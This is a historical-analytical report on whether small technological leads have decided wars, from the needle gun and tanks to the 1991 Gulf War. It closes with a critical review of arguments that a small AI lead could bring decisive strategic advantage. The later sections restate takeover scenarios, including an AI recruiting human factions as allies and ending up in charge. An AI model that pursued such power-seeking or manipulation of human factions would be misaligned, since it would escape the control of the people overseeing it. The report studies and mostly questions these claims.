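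The Austro-Prussian War of 1866 lasted about seven weeks. Austria began converting its muzzle-loaders to breech-loaders in 1867. The conversion was fairly easy, but by then Prussia had annexed several German states and excluded Austria from German affairs, and Austria never regained its position. This case fits the pattern most clearly because Prussia had fully fielded its breech-loaders, Austria needed longer to respond than Prussia needed to win, and the peace terms remained in place after Prussia's lead in rifles ended.

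When Prussia went to war with France in July 1870, it had the worse rifle. In August 1866 France had adopted the Chassepot, a breech-loader with a rubber seal that stopped most of the gas from escaping. It fired at least eight rounds a minute, and its sights went up to 1,200 metres, compared with about 530 for Prussia's needle gun. France had roughly a million Chassepots when the war began. Most of Prussia's Bavarian allies had a rifle worse than either.

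The French rifle killed many Germans. At Gravelotte, on 18 August, the Germans lost about 20,000 men and the French about 12,000. But the French army retreated into the fortress of Metz, where it later surrendered. On 2 September the Germans captured another French army, along with the emperor, at Sedan. Prussia and its allies had mobilised faster and put more men on the frontier. They also had steel breech-loading cannon, which could break up French infantry from beyond rifle range.

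France had another promising weapon, an early machine gun called the mitrailleuse, but had kept it so secret that few soldiers knew how to use it. Officers often placed it among the cannon, too far back to do much good but within reach of the German guns. France lost the war of 1870 quickly even though it had large numbers of a better rifle that Prussia had not copied, so the needle gun's success does not prove that a better rifle is enough to win a war.

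### Gas at Ypres

At about six in the evening on 22 April 1915, German troops north of Ypres, in Belgium, released chlorine from cylinders along 6 kilometres of front. A light wind carried the gas over two French divisions. According to the German official history, translated in *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (Humphries and Maker, 2007), one German division reached its objective in 40 minutes without meeting resistance. By nightfall the Germans had taken 51 guns and about 1,800 unwounded prisoners, and no continuous Allied line remained between the canal north of Ypres and the village of St Julien.

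Germany had too few troops to push through the gap. Its supreme commander, Erich von Falkenhayn, was moving forces to the eastern front and wanted the attack partly to test gas and partly to cover that move. The army at Ypres had asked for an extra division, but he refused. He had few to spare and doubted that the gas would work, and the division might have had to wait weeks for the right wind. From early March, the wind repeatedly delayed the attack. On 22 April, the Germans had planned to attack at 6:45 in the morning, but the long wait left them only an hour or two of daylight.

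The official history defends German conduct at length and argues that the attack was legal, but there was little reason to invent the army's mistakes. An extra division might well have captured Ypres but probably wouldn't have won the war, because the Allies could bring up reserves by rail faster than German infantry could advance on foot.

The surprise did not last. Canadian troops held out against a second gas attack on 24 April with improvised protection, such as wet cloths over their mouths. On 2 May, gas had a "negligible" effect on troops with simple protective devices, according to Humphries and Maker's translation. Britain issued 2.5 million chemically treated hoods in June. At Loos in September, it released 150 tons of chlorine in almost still air, and in three days the gas injured more than 2,600 British soldiers, though only seven died. The wind on the western front usually blew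 towards the Germans, which gave the Allies an advantage.

Mustard gas is a harder case for the pattern. Germany had learned to wait until it had a large stock, and when it introduced the gas in July 1917, it fired more than a million shells in ten days. Masks protected the lungs, but the liquid burned through clothing. In three weeks Britain had more gas casualties than in the previous two years, and it could not use mustard gas itself for 14 months. Even with a large stock and time to use it, Germany did not win a decisive victory. Of the gas casualties admitted to British medical stations from July 1917 until the end of the war, only about 1 percent died, though many were out of action for weeks. The gas also lingered on the ground for days, which made it better for stopping an enemy's advance than for helping one's own.

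### Tanks in 1916–18

Britain sent the first tanks into battle on the Somme on 15 September 1916. The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers* says commanders had set aside 49, of which 32 reached the start line and 18 got into action. The National Army Museum counts only 15 entering no man's land at the start. The attack gained about 2,500 yards on a front of 3 miles. The tanks frightened German infantry and crushed barbed wire. But armour-piercing bullets went through some of them, according to *15 September 1916*, an account of the tanks that supported one British division.

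Winston Churchill later complained that the army had wasted the surprise by using tanks before it had enough of them. Douglas Haig, the commander, wanted any help he could get in a battle already under way. Churchill was right that 18 tanks could not break the German front. But using them early also showed the army what needed fixing, and Germany was slow to react. Its high command at first thought it could defeat tanks without building its own, according to *The Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 1916*. Germany eventually built only about 20 of its main design, while Britain and France built thousands.

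At Cambrai, on 20 November 1917, the British finally attacked with tanks in large numbers and without a long bombardment to warn the Germans. The Australian War Memorial's *Battle of Cambrai* counts 476 tanks, including those in support, and says they helped open a gap about 6 kilometres deep. The reference publisher EBSCO counts 324 tanks in the attack itself and 179 lost by nightfall. Direct hits stopped 65 of the lost tanks, 71 broke down and 43 got stuck. The Germans counter-attacked ten days later and took back much of the ground.

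The attack at Amiens on 8 August 1918 went further, advancing up to about 8 miles on the first day. *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918* (Blaber, 2015) finds that 430 tanks fought that day but only 38 were in action by 11 August. Heavy tanks could run for about 200 miles before important parts wore out. Their crews breathed exhaust fumes in the heat and needed two days' rest after about eight hours. Of the 582 tanks that went for salvage by late September, only 14 were beyond repair, but the workshops were short of spare parts, and the infantry kept advancing while the tanks waited.

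German gunners improved too. Blaber reports that they knocked out about 25 percent of the tanks engaged in August and about 40 percent in September. He concludes that tanks were a useful auxiliary but never important enough to set the pace of the advance. Tanks probably made the first day at Amiens much more successful. But it is hard to argue that they decided the war, because by then Germany was also running out of men and American troops were arriving in large numbers.

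### How Britain lost its lead in tanks

In 1927 Britain assembled the first experimental force of tanks, motorised infantry and artillery, but soon disbanded it because governments wanted to save money and the army's usual work was policing an empire. The 1919 peace treaty banned Germany from having tanks, but German officers studied the British trials closely, tested tanks secretly in the Soviet Union, and formed their first three armoured divisions in 1935.

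Germany attacked in the west in May 1940 with about 2,400 tanks, while France alone had more than 3,000. About three-fifths of the German tanks were light models armed only with machine guns or a 20-millimetre cannon. The French Char B1 had 60 millimetres of armour, twice as much as the best German tanks, and the British Matilda had even more. At the village of Stonne, on 16 May, one Char B1 destroyed 13 German tanks and survived about 140 hits.

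The German tanks had less obvious advantages. Nearly all had radios, while many French tanks had none. The larger German models had a three-man turret, so the commander could watch the battle. In most French tanks, the commander also had to load and fire the gun. Germany also put its tanks into ten divisions with their own motorised infantry, artillery and engineers, while France spread many of its tanks among infantry units. Seven of the German divisions went through the Ardennes forest, where the French had placed weak forces.

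Tanks did not win the campaign alone. At Sedan on 13 May, infantry and engineers crossed the Meuse in boats while aircraft bombed the defenders, and most of the tanks followed later. But those tanks reached the Channel a week afterwards and cut off the best Allied armies. France signed an armistice on 22 June. Germany won even though it did not have the first tanks, the most tanks, or the tanks with the best armour and guns.

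The result fits the pattern poorly if the lead means having tanks first, because Britain had them 19 years before Germany formed its first armoured divisions and gained no lasting advantage. It fits much better if the lead means knowing how to use tanks. Germany used that knowledge to defeat France in six weeks, and the Allies needed years to acquire it. Against the Soviet Union, which had more room to retreat and more men to lose, Germany won enormous battles with the same methods in 1941 but did not win the war. By November 1942 the Soviets had tank corps good enough to surround a German army at Stalingrad.

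## What separates the leads that decided outcomes from those that did not?

The needle gun helped Prussia reorder Germany in seven weeks, while the Me 262 jet fighter did almost nothing for Nazi Germany. Historians have long disagreed about how much the weapons themselves explain such differences. At one extreme is technological determinism, the view that a technology produces its results regardless of who uses it or how. Few historians defend it by name, but many people assume something like it when they say a weapon won a war.

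### The argument over super-weapons

Kelly DeVries disputed the longbow's reputation as a battle-winner in 1997. In a newer theory, three scientists who had studied how quickly armour exhausts a soldier drew conclusions about the French defeat at Agincourt. DeVries (2015) raised the same objection to this theory in *Technological Determinisms of Victory at the Battle of Agincourt*, arguing that armour and the longbow both played a part in the battle but that neither determined its result. George Raudzens tried a broader test in 1990, looking for measurable evidence that the weapons historians had called war-winning had won wars, and found that it was usually missing.

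Trevor Dupuy, an American officer turned military historian, reached a similar position from casualty figures. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* describes his 1964 study for the US Army. Weapons have become far deadlier since 1600, but average daily casualty rates in battle have mostly fallen, with some exceptions in the nineteenth century, because armies changed how they fought. Dupuy concluded that integrating a weapon into tactics and organisation mattered much more than inventing it.

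In Dupuy's view, only six armies had matched their weapons and tactics well enough to win decisively with small losses. They include the English longbow armies, the German army of 1940, and Napoleon's army, which used much the same muskets and cannon as its enemies. Dupuy allowed that strategic nuclear weapons might be the one exception to the rule that a weapon needs a new tactical system. The historian Alex Roland also treated nuclear weapons as a special case, arguing in *Technology and War* (1997) that they explain the steep fall in war casualties after 1945.

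Other historians think the sceptics have overcorrected, particularly about modern war. Zimmerman (2019), in *Neither Catapults nor Atomic Bombs*, responds to DeVries by looking at warfare since the industrial revolution. Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, argues that technology has changed warfare more than anything else. He imagines Alexander the Great brought back to command in Afghanistan. Alexander would understand the terrain, the need for surprise and the enemy's morale, but he would not understand aircraft or satellites, which a sergeant under his command could use better.

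Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, weighs DeVries against Zimmerman, concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic, and advises historians to find clearer language. Roland prefers a metaphor from the medievalist Lynn White, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Chariots dominated war in the Near East for centuries, and Egypt and the Hittites brought perhaps 5,000 to Kadesh in 1275 BC, where neither side won a clear victory. Within about a century, chariots had lost their dominance, and historians still don't agree why.

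That advice is sensible, because determinism is too easy to refute. A weapon can be far from guaranteeing victory and still decide a close war. Roland's argument also leaves open who benefits, since a technology can transform how everyone fights without doing much for the side that had it first.

### Adoption capacity and the aircraft carrier

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Japanese and American navies made the most of it. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains that the British were the best at using battleships and at first wanted carriers mainly so that aircraft could spot for the battleships' guns. The Americans and Japanese had less invested in the battleship, and came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. In December 1941, six Japanese carriers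 sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor.

In Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, how fast a military innovation spreads and who gains from it depend on how much money and organisational change it requires. An innovation spreads slowly if each unit is expensive and has no civilian use, and faster if companies also want the technology, as they wanted railways. It is hard to adopt if it changes what a force thinks its main job is, or lowers the standing of the officers who run the force.

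Rich states can usually keep their lead when money is the main obstacle to adopting a technology. When the obstacle is organisational, a rising power can overtake the leading one, which may be the slowest to change because its officers have succeeded under the old system. Aircraft carriers presented both obstacles. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. When Horowitz wrote, China had been working on it for 20 years and was only beginning to be competent.

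The British case does not fit the theory neatly. In November 1940, 21 British biplanes from a single carrier put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto, so the Royal Navy did learn to attack with carriers. For most of the interwar period, the RAF controlled the navy's aircraft, which held naval aviation back for reasons that had little to do with faith in battleships. Many American and Japanese admirals also still believed in battleships until 1941.

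Adoption capacity is also hard to measure in advance. Horowitz acknowledges that explanations based on an organisation's culture can become circular, because we often learn whether a force can adopt something only when it tries. The theory still helps explain why an inventor's lead in time may bring so little advantage. Britain, for example, had a long enough lead, but others used the technology better.

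### Biddle's theory of force employment

Stephen Biddle's theory starts from the fact that by 1914, firepower could destroy any troops who moved in the open in large numbers. Armies have survived since 1918 by reducing their exposure. They spread out, hide, dig in, and move in small groups while other troops fire to keep the enemy's heads down. They also make infantry, tanks and artillery support one another, and they defend in depth with reserves behind the front. Biddle calls this combination the "modern system".

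Armies that have not mastered the modern system suffer more with each improvement in enemy weapons, while armies that have mastered it give the enemy much less to shoot at. Better technology should therefore widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change fairly little between two skilled ones. One of Biddle's test cases is a British attack near Caen in July 1944. The British had far more tanks than the Germans and the support of about 2,000 bombers, but a deep German defence stopped them after roughly seven miles and knocked out several hundred tanks.

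In the 2004 book that sets out the theory, Biddle also tested how well the standard measures of national strength, which combine factors such as population, industry and military spending, predict the winners of wars. They did about as well as a coin toss. This is a serious problem for judging power by resources, but it supports Biddle's theory only indirectly, because the standard datasets don't record how well armies used cover or coordinated their arms. The tests therefore could not measure force employment.

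More recent data suggest a larger role for weapons. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each country adopted 29 kinds of weapon, from flintlock muskets to armed drones, and compares the two sides in 103 wars between states. Countries that started a war won 89 percent of the time when their arms were more advanced than their target's and 50 percent of the time when their arms were less advanced, counting a draw as half a win.

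That gap of 39 percentage points shrinks to 22 after controlling for material resources and whether each side was a democracy. The remaining gap could still reflect skill, because states that adopt weapons early may also train their armies better. Hariri and Wingender present the result only as a correlation. They also count a side that is one weapon ahead the same as a side that is ten ahead, so their figures can't show how much a small lead helps. Their list of weapons leaves out ships, radar and nuclear weapons.

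### The Gulf War of 1991

The 1991 Gulf War is the best test of technology against skill. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has used its one-sided result to illustrate what a lead in AI could do. According to Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, the American-led coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240 to the enemy, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory was more than ten times as high. Every published forecast of coalition losses was too high, and even the closest was off by a factor of three.

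The coalition had a large lead in equipment. The American M1A1 tank had thermal sights, which show heat and so work at night and through dust. Its gun could destroy a tank 3,000 metres away, and its frontal armour stopped most Iraqi shells. Coalition aircraft with guided bombs attacked for almost six weeks before the ground offensive, and the Iraqi air force could not stop them.

Biddle argues that none of this alone can explain the result. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. US Marines attacked in tanks designed in the 1960s, without thermal sights or the newest armour, and lost fewer than the army did. In training exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1 tanks regularly lost to a highly skilled American opposing force using simulated Iraqi-type tanks. Poor Iraqi skill can't be the whole explanation either,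 since other armies have fought as badly without losing so heavily while inflicting so little damage.

The fighting at 73 Easting, a map line in the Iraqi desert, shows how the two combined. On 26 February, in a sandstorm, an American cavalry troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles ran into a prepared position of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best force. In about 40 minutes the troop destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the battle, American units had destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one Bradley and one soldier to Iraqi fire.

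The Iraqis had made some basic mistakes. They had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the sand marked their positions on the flat plain and did not stop American shells. Their forward observers gave no warning. Many crews had left their tanks because of the air attacks, and when the first shells landed, some probably mistook them for another bombing raid and ran to their shelters.

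The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre, had built an unusually detailed computer simulation of the battle. Biddle used it to vary American technology and Iraqi mistakes separately. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning (as in the real battle) | 2 |
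| Both | None | Almost 50 |
| Both | No warning | 5 |
| Both | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Both, but the Americans arrive strung out | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

Correcting both Iraqi mistakes raised American losses about as much as removing both American advantages. A tank dug in below ground level stays hidden until its own crew can see a target, so in a sandstorm the shooting starts at short range, where thermal sights help much less. But correcting only one mistake barely helped the Iraqis as long as the Americans had all their technology.

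None of these simulation runs takes technology away from the Americans while the Iraqis defend without mistakes, so they don't show how much superior equipment helps against a skilled enemy. "No mistakes" is also a very high standard, because apart from the two mistakes, the model gave Iraqi troops American levels of skill, which few armies could hope to reach.

In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) sets out and answers several analysts' arguments that he had undervalued technology. Daryl Press thought that better equipment and better soldiers would each have been enough alone. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. Technology also seemed to be enough at Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks could not get through the M1A1's armour even from close range.

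Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is usually easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits, so the battle was hardly a test against skilled opponents, yet those tanks still knocked out four M1A1s by hitting the thinner armour on their sides or rear. These are good answers, but Press and Biddle were partly asking different questions. Press wanted to explain why the coalition won easily, while Biddle, who agrees that its victory surprised nobody, wanted to explain why it lost so few people.

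Thomas Keaney gave more credit to air power. Press disagreed with this too, and later argued in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (2001) that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought the most important factor was the coalition's better knowledge of where everyone was, and accused Biddle of building a theory on one short battle. Biddle pointed out that the simulations took up only about eight of the article's 40 pages. But the simulations are the only part that varies technology and skill separately, and nobody has shown that other battles would give similar numbers.

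By this report's definition, the coalition's technology was probably not decisive in the war, because the coalition would very likely have won with older weapons. The technology did help determine how many coalition soldiers died. Biddle suspects that Iraqis with American equipment would have lost about as badly if they had used it no more skillfully than their own. If so, the coalition needed modern weapons and much greater skill, but not better weapons than Iraq's.

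### Are weapons becoming harder to copy?

Most leads in earlier sections ended when a rival copied the weapon or found a counter. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that a latecomer no longer saves much time or money by using the leader's research for free, as many scholars have assumed it does. Before the First World War, Germany could build a rival to HMS *Dreadnought* with the industry it had. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite its spies and its much larger economy.

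Advanced military technology is hard to copy because thousands of details have to be right. The Gillis point out in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that a jet engine that fails once in a thousand times is not good enough for a fighter with only one engine. Much of the knowledge that prevents such failures is tacit, so engineers learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. That makes it hard to steal, according to a former US defence secretary and his co-authors, whom the Gillis quote in War on the Rocks.

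Robert Farley objected in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (The Diplomat, 2019) that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much simpler than a stealth fighter. The history of stealth fighters partly supports both sides. America's F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, a gap of more than 11 years, compared with 34 months for *Dreadnought*. But complexity only delayed China, which has since built several hundred J-20s.

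Rivals also copy faster when they feel threatened. Hariri and Wingender find that even the leading military powers took five to ten years on average to adopt a new kind of weapon. States at war in a weapon's first ten years adopted it two and a half to three years sooner than others, and states with a neighbour that had it adopted it three to four years sooner.

The Gillis' argument is about copying a technology, but a rival may be able to counter it without a copy. Germany could detect Britain's bomber radar long before it could copy it. Greater complexity can even make countering a device easier relative to copying it, because a device that works only if everything goes right gives an enemy more ways to make it fail.

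### The cases compared

The table applies the first section's notation to the main cases and a few others. L is the lead, F is the time needed to field useful numbers, and E is the time needed to achieve the outcome. L and F start at the first working or adopted version, except for the Me 262, where they start at the production order, and the U-boat radar, where they start at first use. Most of the figures are rough.

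| Case | L | F | E | Opponent's access | Organisation | Numbers | What it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English longbow against France | About a century | Complete by the 1340s | A day per battle; generations for the war | Could copy, rarely did | Paid companies, strong defensive tactics | Thousands of archers | Battles |
| Early guns within Europe | Almost none | A century or more | Varied | Open trade in guns and gunners | Slow to develop | Few at first | Little before the sieges of about 1450 |
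| Ottoman guns against the Mamluks | Never closed | Complete by 1516 | 5 months | Had cannon, looked down on handguns | Trained gunners | Many | Helped decide the war and a lasting order |
| Ngāpuhi muskets | About 21 years | 11–14 years | Months | Same traders | Tactics built around the musket | At least 1,000 by 1821 | Campaigns |
| Needle gun against Austria | About 26 years | About 25 years | 7 weeks | Saw it in use in 1864 | Trained infantry, good staff | Whole infantry | Helped decide the war and a lasting order |
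| British radar, 1940 | Almost none | 42–55 months | 4 months | Had better sets | Dowding system, no German equal | 21 stations by 1939 | Air battle |
| Airborne radar against U-boats, 1943 | 6–7 months | Included in E | 3 months | Captured a similar set | Experienced crews | Enough to cover convoys | Helped decide a campaign |
| Me 262 | About 14 months | About 18 months | Many months | Own jets; attacks on airfields | Too few trained pilots, little fuel | About 180 in units | Nothing |
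| Atomic bombs against Japan | Never closed | 3 weeks | 8 days | None | One special unit | 2 | Perhaps the date of surrender |
| Atomic monopoly against the Soviet Union | 49 months | 36–48 months | Years, by American plans | Spies and its own programme | Poor until about 1949 | 9 bombs in 1946, 50 in 1948 | No war; may have helped create NATO |
| Coalition weapons, 1991 | Years | Complete | 6 weeks | Soviet exports | Excellent | Larger force overall | Coalition casualties |

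The length of the lead does not separate the successes from the failures. A few months were enough against the U-boats, and a century was not enough to conquer France. The successes have five things in common, though the fifth matters only for a lasting order:

1. The side with the lead fielded useful numbers and achieved its aim before the enemy had a copy or a counter.
2. Those numbers could do enough damage, or prevent enough, to change the result.
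3. Its forces had the training, supplies and command arrangements to use the technology well.
4. The outcome was in doubt without the technology.
5. The winner used the lead to gain something that lasted after the lead ended, such as territory or a treaty.

The Me 262 did not meet the first condition, and the V-2 did not meet the second. In 1870, France's Chassepot rifle easily met the first but could not make up for the French army's other weaknesses. The coalition of 1991 met the first three, but the result was hardly in doubt. Ngāpuhi won their campaigns but did not meet the fifth condition.

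Some cases fit badly. British radar and German tanks in 1940 fit only if knowing how to use a technology counts as a technological lead, which stretches the term a long way. If the French habit of refusing battle counts as a countermeasure to the longbow, England's lead was far shorter than the table suggests.

Mustard gas is the most awkward case. It failed mainly on the second condition, but nobody could be sure of that when Germany first used it. Often we can tell whether a new weapon does enough only after a war, so this condition is not much help in predicting the next case.

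The atomic bombs dropped on Japan do not fit Dupuy's pattern, since two bombs and one special unit hardly amounted to a new tactical system. Yet they had an effect that a few earlier weapons could not have had. Japan had already lost when they were dropped, and the Soviet Union attacked in the same week, so we can't tell from them whether a few sufficiently powerful weapons can win a war without the other conditions.

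## What is claimed about small leads in AI?

People who call a small lead in AI decisive may mean any of three things. The battlefield claim is that the side with the slightly better model wins battles now. The temporary-edge claim is that the first state with AGI will have a large advantage until its rivals catch up. The permanent-dominance claim is that a lead of a few months could last indefinitely if it comes just before an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research.

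Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others. The English won battles with the longbow but lost the Hundred Years' War, and the American atomic monopoly gave a large advantage that lasted about four years.

The best-known arguments about AI leads don't rely on the battlefield claim, because they concern systems far more capable than today's. People who work on defence often doubt that claim. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, written for the AI company OpenAI, and the interviewees often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues themselves thought AI was not yet changing the foundations of national power, either because it was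 not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use it.

The temporary-edge claim has more support, including from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The permanent-dominance claim is the most controversial. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call it the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The doctrine relies on a concept the philosopher Nick Bostrom named more than a decade earlier.

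### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. He thought this depended largely on the speed of takeoff, AI's rise from roughly human ability to far above it. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any other starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, and none is likely to get far enough ahead.

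Bostrom compared these speeds with the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in six earlier technology races.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
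| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

These gaps depend on what counts as having a technology. Bostrom also lists a Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1953, but the 36-month gap he gives fits the more advanced design of 1955. He puts the United States four months ahead in intercontinental missiles, although the rocket that launched the first Soviet satellite in 1957 was an intercontinental missile. Still, his conclusion that rivals usually trail by a few months to a few years is reasonable. That lag is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The table doesn't show what the leader gained during the lead, and even the 60-month lead did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union.

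With a takeoff of intermediate length, a rival can start before the leader finishes and still lose. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that takes a year, with the leader starting six months before its rival. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. Then the AI does most of it, and reaches superintelligence in three more months. At that point the rival is only halfway through its own takeoff and still relies mainly on people, so the leader has six months to shut it down.

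Bostrom's model of the process is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does much of the work of improving itself, any gain in its intelligence adds to that effort. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months until the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as people do. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months capability has risen a thousandfold.

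Suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind. When the leader's AI first matches the human contribution, it is about 1.26 times as capable as the rival's. When the leader's AI has improved a thousandfold from that point, the rival's has improved less than fourfold from the same starting point. The leader's AI is then more than 250 times as capable, though the lead in time is still six months. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Bostrom's curve goes to infinity at 18 months, which physical limits would prevent, and if AI became harder to improve as it got better, the gap could stay small.

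Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter, includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that a small group with better technology will usually still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, and will normally sell or lease the technology, which is worth more when more people use it. By his estimate, a project with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. AI budgets have grown a great deal since then, and by the same reasoning a company spending 100 billion dollars a year would need to become only about 100 times as productive, which is still a very large increase.

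### How 30 years became four months

Christiano expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this forecast and argued that one project might still be able to take over the world.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo started from the claim that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. His examples included warships, which went out of date within a decade or so in the nineteenth century, and Germany in 1939, which he thought would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. He admitted that he was no historian. The German example is doubtful, because an army sent back to 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts that the world could not yet supply.

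Kokotajlo reasoned that if change runs 10 times faster, 3 years will bring as much progress as 30 years did before, and if it runs 100 times faster, just under four months will be enough. A lead of between four months and three years might therefore give a decisive strategic advantage, and leads of that length are common in technology. He put the chance that a single project would gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more, even if takeoff was gradual.

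Kokotajlo then had to explain how one project could stay ahead when the rest of the world was doing more research. In his model, each project makes discoveries and chooses whether to publish them for everyone to use or hoard them for itself. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if its rivals together discover far more. It also adds to its hoard faster than any rival does, so the gap grows.

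Leaks, spying and the need to sell products could all reduce the stock of technology that a leading AI company keeps to itself. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thought that an AI company could keep secrets more easily than a whole economy, and that spying would not speed up as much as research. Investors or a government could support the company for years without sales. In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead and is still six months ahead midway through takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years. Five years is well short of his own 30-year standard.

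Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* in early 2021. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Faster progress makes each month of lead more valuable, but it also reduces the number of months that a given lead in ideas lasts. Suppose the leader has hoarded 300 ideas and its rival can gain 100 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If research everywhere speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and catches up in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need to hoard 3,000 ideas.

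Kokotajlo compared two AI projects to identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The lead in time likewise stays constant if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from published work, that lead shrinks dramatically, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

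The correction weakens the argument most if many groups contribute to AI progress and share much of what they learn, and much less if one project produces most of its own progress. Kokotajlo still thought that a company responsible for 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He also stood by the claim that 30 years had been enough in the industrial era. But he told a reader that he had overturned his core argument and arrived at something close to the opposite conclusion.

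Christiano also conceded that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up. He doubted only that a company or other small project could do it. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to defeat the American government in a war if it could take it over through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery".

### The conquistador argument

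The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru seem to show that a small group can take over a much larger society. In the discussion of Grace's summary, one reader offered them as examples of decisive strategic advantage, and others answered that disease and local allies were major reasons the Spanish won. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions, and somehow end up in charge when the fighting stopped.

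The Spaniards' reliance on allies is a good reason to doubt that an AI takeover must look like robots fighting humans. It also makes the conquests weaker evidence about technology, because some of the Spaniards' success was due to their allies rather than to steel and horses. Nor can the conquests show how much a lead of a few months in AI would matter, because the Spanish lead was large. The peoples of Mexico and Peru had no iron weapons and had never seen a horse.

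### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) brought the argument to a much wider audience. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, people across the technology industry and government read it.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a century of progress in ten years, and illustrates the scale by listing what the last hundred years produced, including radar, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb.

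Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show how much military advantage such progress could bring. He credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and notes that it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. At ten times the normal speed, two or three years would bring 20 or 30 years of progress, roughly matching the coalition's lead, though one year would bring only ten. However, Biddle's simulations suggest that Iraqi mistakes mattered about as much as American technology, which weakens the comparison.

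Aschenbrenner separately argues that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because in a fast intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far better than any human. The first superhuman systems might be enough on their own, perhaps by shutting down enemy forces through hacking or by threatening enemy leaders with drone swarms. The Gulf War doesn't support this argument, because the lead there was 20 or 30 years, and three months at ten times the normal speed equals only two and a half years of ordinary progress. A three-month lead would be decisive only if the explosion were much faster or a single new capability were powerful enough to defeat an enemy.

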